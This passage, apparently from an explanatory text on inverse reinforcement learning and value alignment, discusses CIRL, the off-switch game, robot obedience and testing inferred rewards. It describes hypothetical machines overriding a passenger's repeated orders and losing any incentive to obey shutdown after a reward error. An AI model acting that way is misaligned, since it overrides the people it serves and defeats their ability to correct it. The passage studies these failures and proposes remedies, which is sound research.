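The proof covers only very small errors. For trips of ten steps with β = 1, feature vectors no longer than 1 and true weights of length 1, it holds only if the assumed randomness is off by no more than about 1%. The commuter's case falls well outside these conditions, because the reward function that explains her trips wrongly includes a 33-minute dislike of the shortcut.

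### Asking about what the record leaves out

A robot can also ask a person to demonstrate whatever their earlier behaviour left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

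Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β:

Pr(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

φ is a feature of the path, such as its total distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how reliably she attends to it. Her demonstrations reveal only the product of β and θ. A strong preference with little attention (θ = 2, β = 0.1) therefore looks the same as a weak preference with full attention (θ = 0.2, β = 1).

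The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or didn't try to control the feature. If a feature seems neglected, the robot names it and asks for new demonstrations. It then gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

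Twelve people gave new demonstrations to a real robot arm after receiving no guidance, watching the robot carry out its current plan, or hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The true reward of the paths that the robot rated highest, as a share of the possible range, rose by 0.021 when people heard about the uncertain feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

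Much of this gain came from how the researchers weighted the data. Without the special weights, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation still mattered because it gave the researchers a reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Explanations didn't significantly reduce reported workload. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

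The study tested the robot's questions, but the explanation always named the correct feature, so it didn't test whether the robot could find the right questions to ask. The researchers also told participants which four goals mattered, so the robot wasn't learning the participants' own wishes. The robot's detection method looks for inconsistency and could miss a mistake that someone makes consistently. The commuter takes the main road on 99% of mornings, so a system like this would probably infer that she had chosen it carefully and not ask her about it.

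### Treating the reward as unknown

In ordinary IRL, a machine infers a reward function and then acts on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines learning and acting in a single game. The person and the machine both try to earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine gives each candidate reward function a probability, updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses actions by their expected reward. The machine therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it.

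"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, the machine makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If she makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. She does better by showing that she is nearly indifferent than by making what she likes best. The machine also has to know whether she is teaching, because someone who makes two staples without thinking about the machine may be nearly indifferent too.

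Uncertainty about the reward also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to a user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the machine waits for the user's approval, and the user would block a harmful plan, the expected value is 8. But once the machine is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, waiting adds only 0.02, and even a slight delay may reduce the plan's value by more than that.

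### Confident in the wrong reward

A machine that has good reason to be confident about what a person wants may be right to stop asking her. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better than one that follows every order, because it can correct her mistakes. They also show that the robot's performance can suffer if it misjudges which features she cares about or how rational she is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes cases in which a programming error in the reward function leaves a machine with no incentive to obey a shutdown command.

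Suppose a self-driving car's candidate reward functions depend only on time and cost. A passenger who is frightened of motorways tells it to take the next exit, but staying on the motorway scores at least 2 higher under every candidate. Under the car's model with β = 1, such an order has a probability of at most 12% and counts as a mistake. If the car acts on its own estimate, it will stay on the motorway however often she repeats the order, because new evidence can only shift probability between candidates that all favour staying. This is true even if the car is very uncertain about how she weighs time against money.

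Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. One way is to include more features than the person is likely to care about, since a robot that considers more possible motives is less likely to dismiss an order as a mistake. They also suggest having the robot obey its early orders regardless, while checking whether it would otherwise have disobeyed. Frequent disagreement while the robot still knows very little about the person suggests that its model is wrong. This check could reveal the car's problem at the passenger's first order, but it might miss a fear that she first feels months later.

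Another reply is to estimate β as the orders arrive. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) uses a low estimate as a sign that none of the robot's candidates explains what the person is doing. Five orders to leave the motorway have a probability of at most 0.00002 at β = 1, but 0.03 at β = 0, where orders are random. The car would quickly conclude that its model doesn't explain her orders. However, if it treats them as random, it learns nothing from them and still prefers the motorway. It needs a separate rule to obey or stop when its model fails.

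Carey argues that shutdown commands should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of the system working, rather than on the whole reward model being right. That would help the frightened passenger, but not someone like the commuter on her detour, who doesn't notice the harm and so has no reason to press a stop button.

### Checking a reward before using it

Reading an inferred reward function can reveal values that make no sense. In Barnes and colleagues' model, for example, a large reward drew attention to the gated road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private. A doctor who read Yu and colleagues' weights might question why putting a patient back on a ventilator counted for so little. But a plausible value can still be false. Someone who reads that a driver has a 33-minute dislike of a road can't tell from that value that the driver has never heard of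 it.

Potential shaping can also make a harmless reward function look strange, as with the large bonus for driving onto a bridge, which a later penalty cancels. An inspector can remove such terms before reading the reward function by using the first step of Skalse and Abate's distance measure, but this requires assuming a discount rate and transition dynamics. Reward functions represented by neural networks are even harder to inspect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used tools that highlight which parts of an input affect the reward. The study found that learned rewards often depended on incidental details of the environment, but the tools also often highlighted irrelevant changes.

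Repeating the inference under different assumptions shows whether a decision depends on them. The commuter's app changes its advice when β goes from 0.2 to 0.4, which is a clear warning. But agreement between versions proves little if they share a mistake. An app that tried only values of β below 0.3 would recommend the detour every time.

Tests on simulated people with known reward functions can expose programming errors, but not biases that nobody thought to simulate. Questioning a real person can reveal some of those. The commuter, for example, might say that she would have no preference between the roads if both took the same time, which would contradict the inferred dislike. Her answers are useful only for choices that she understands and can judge without bias. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest "driver's test" that can check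 whether a machine's values match a person's, and prove that, under idealised conditions, a fixed number of questions can be enough for an unlimited range of environments.

Without such conditions, passing a test gives less assurance. If a reward function gives the right answer in 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong in no more than about 1% of similar cases. But a planner that searches for the highest reward may choose one of the cases the reward function gets wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 routes, where the reward function badly overrated only one, a check of 300 random routes would miss the error 70% of the time. A tester who looked at the route the planner chose would find the error immediately. After correcting the reward function, the tester needs new cases, because a reward function adjusted until it passes the old ones may still fail elsewhere.
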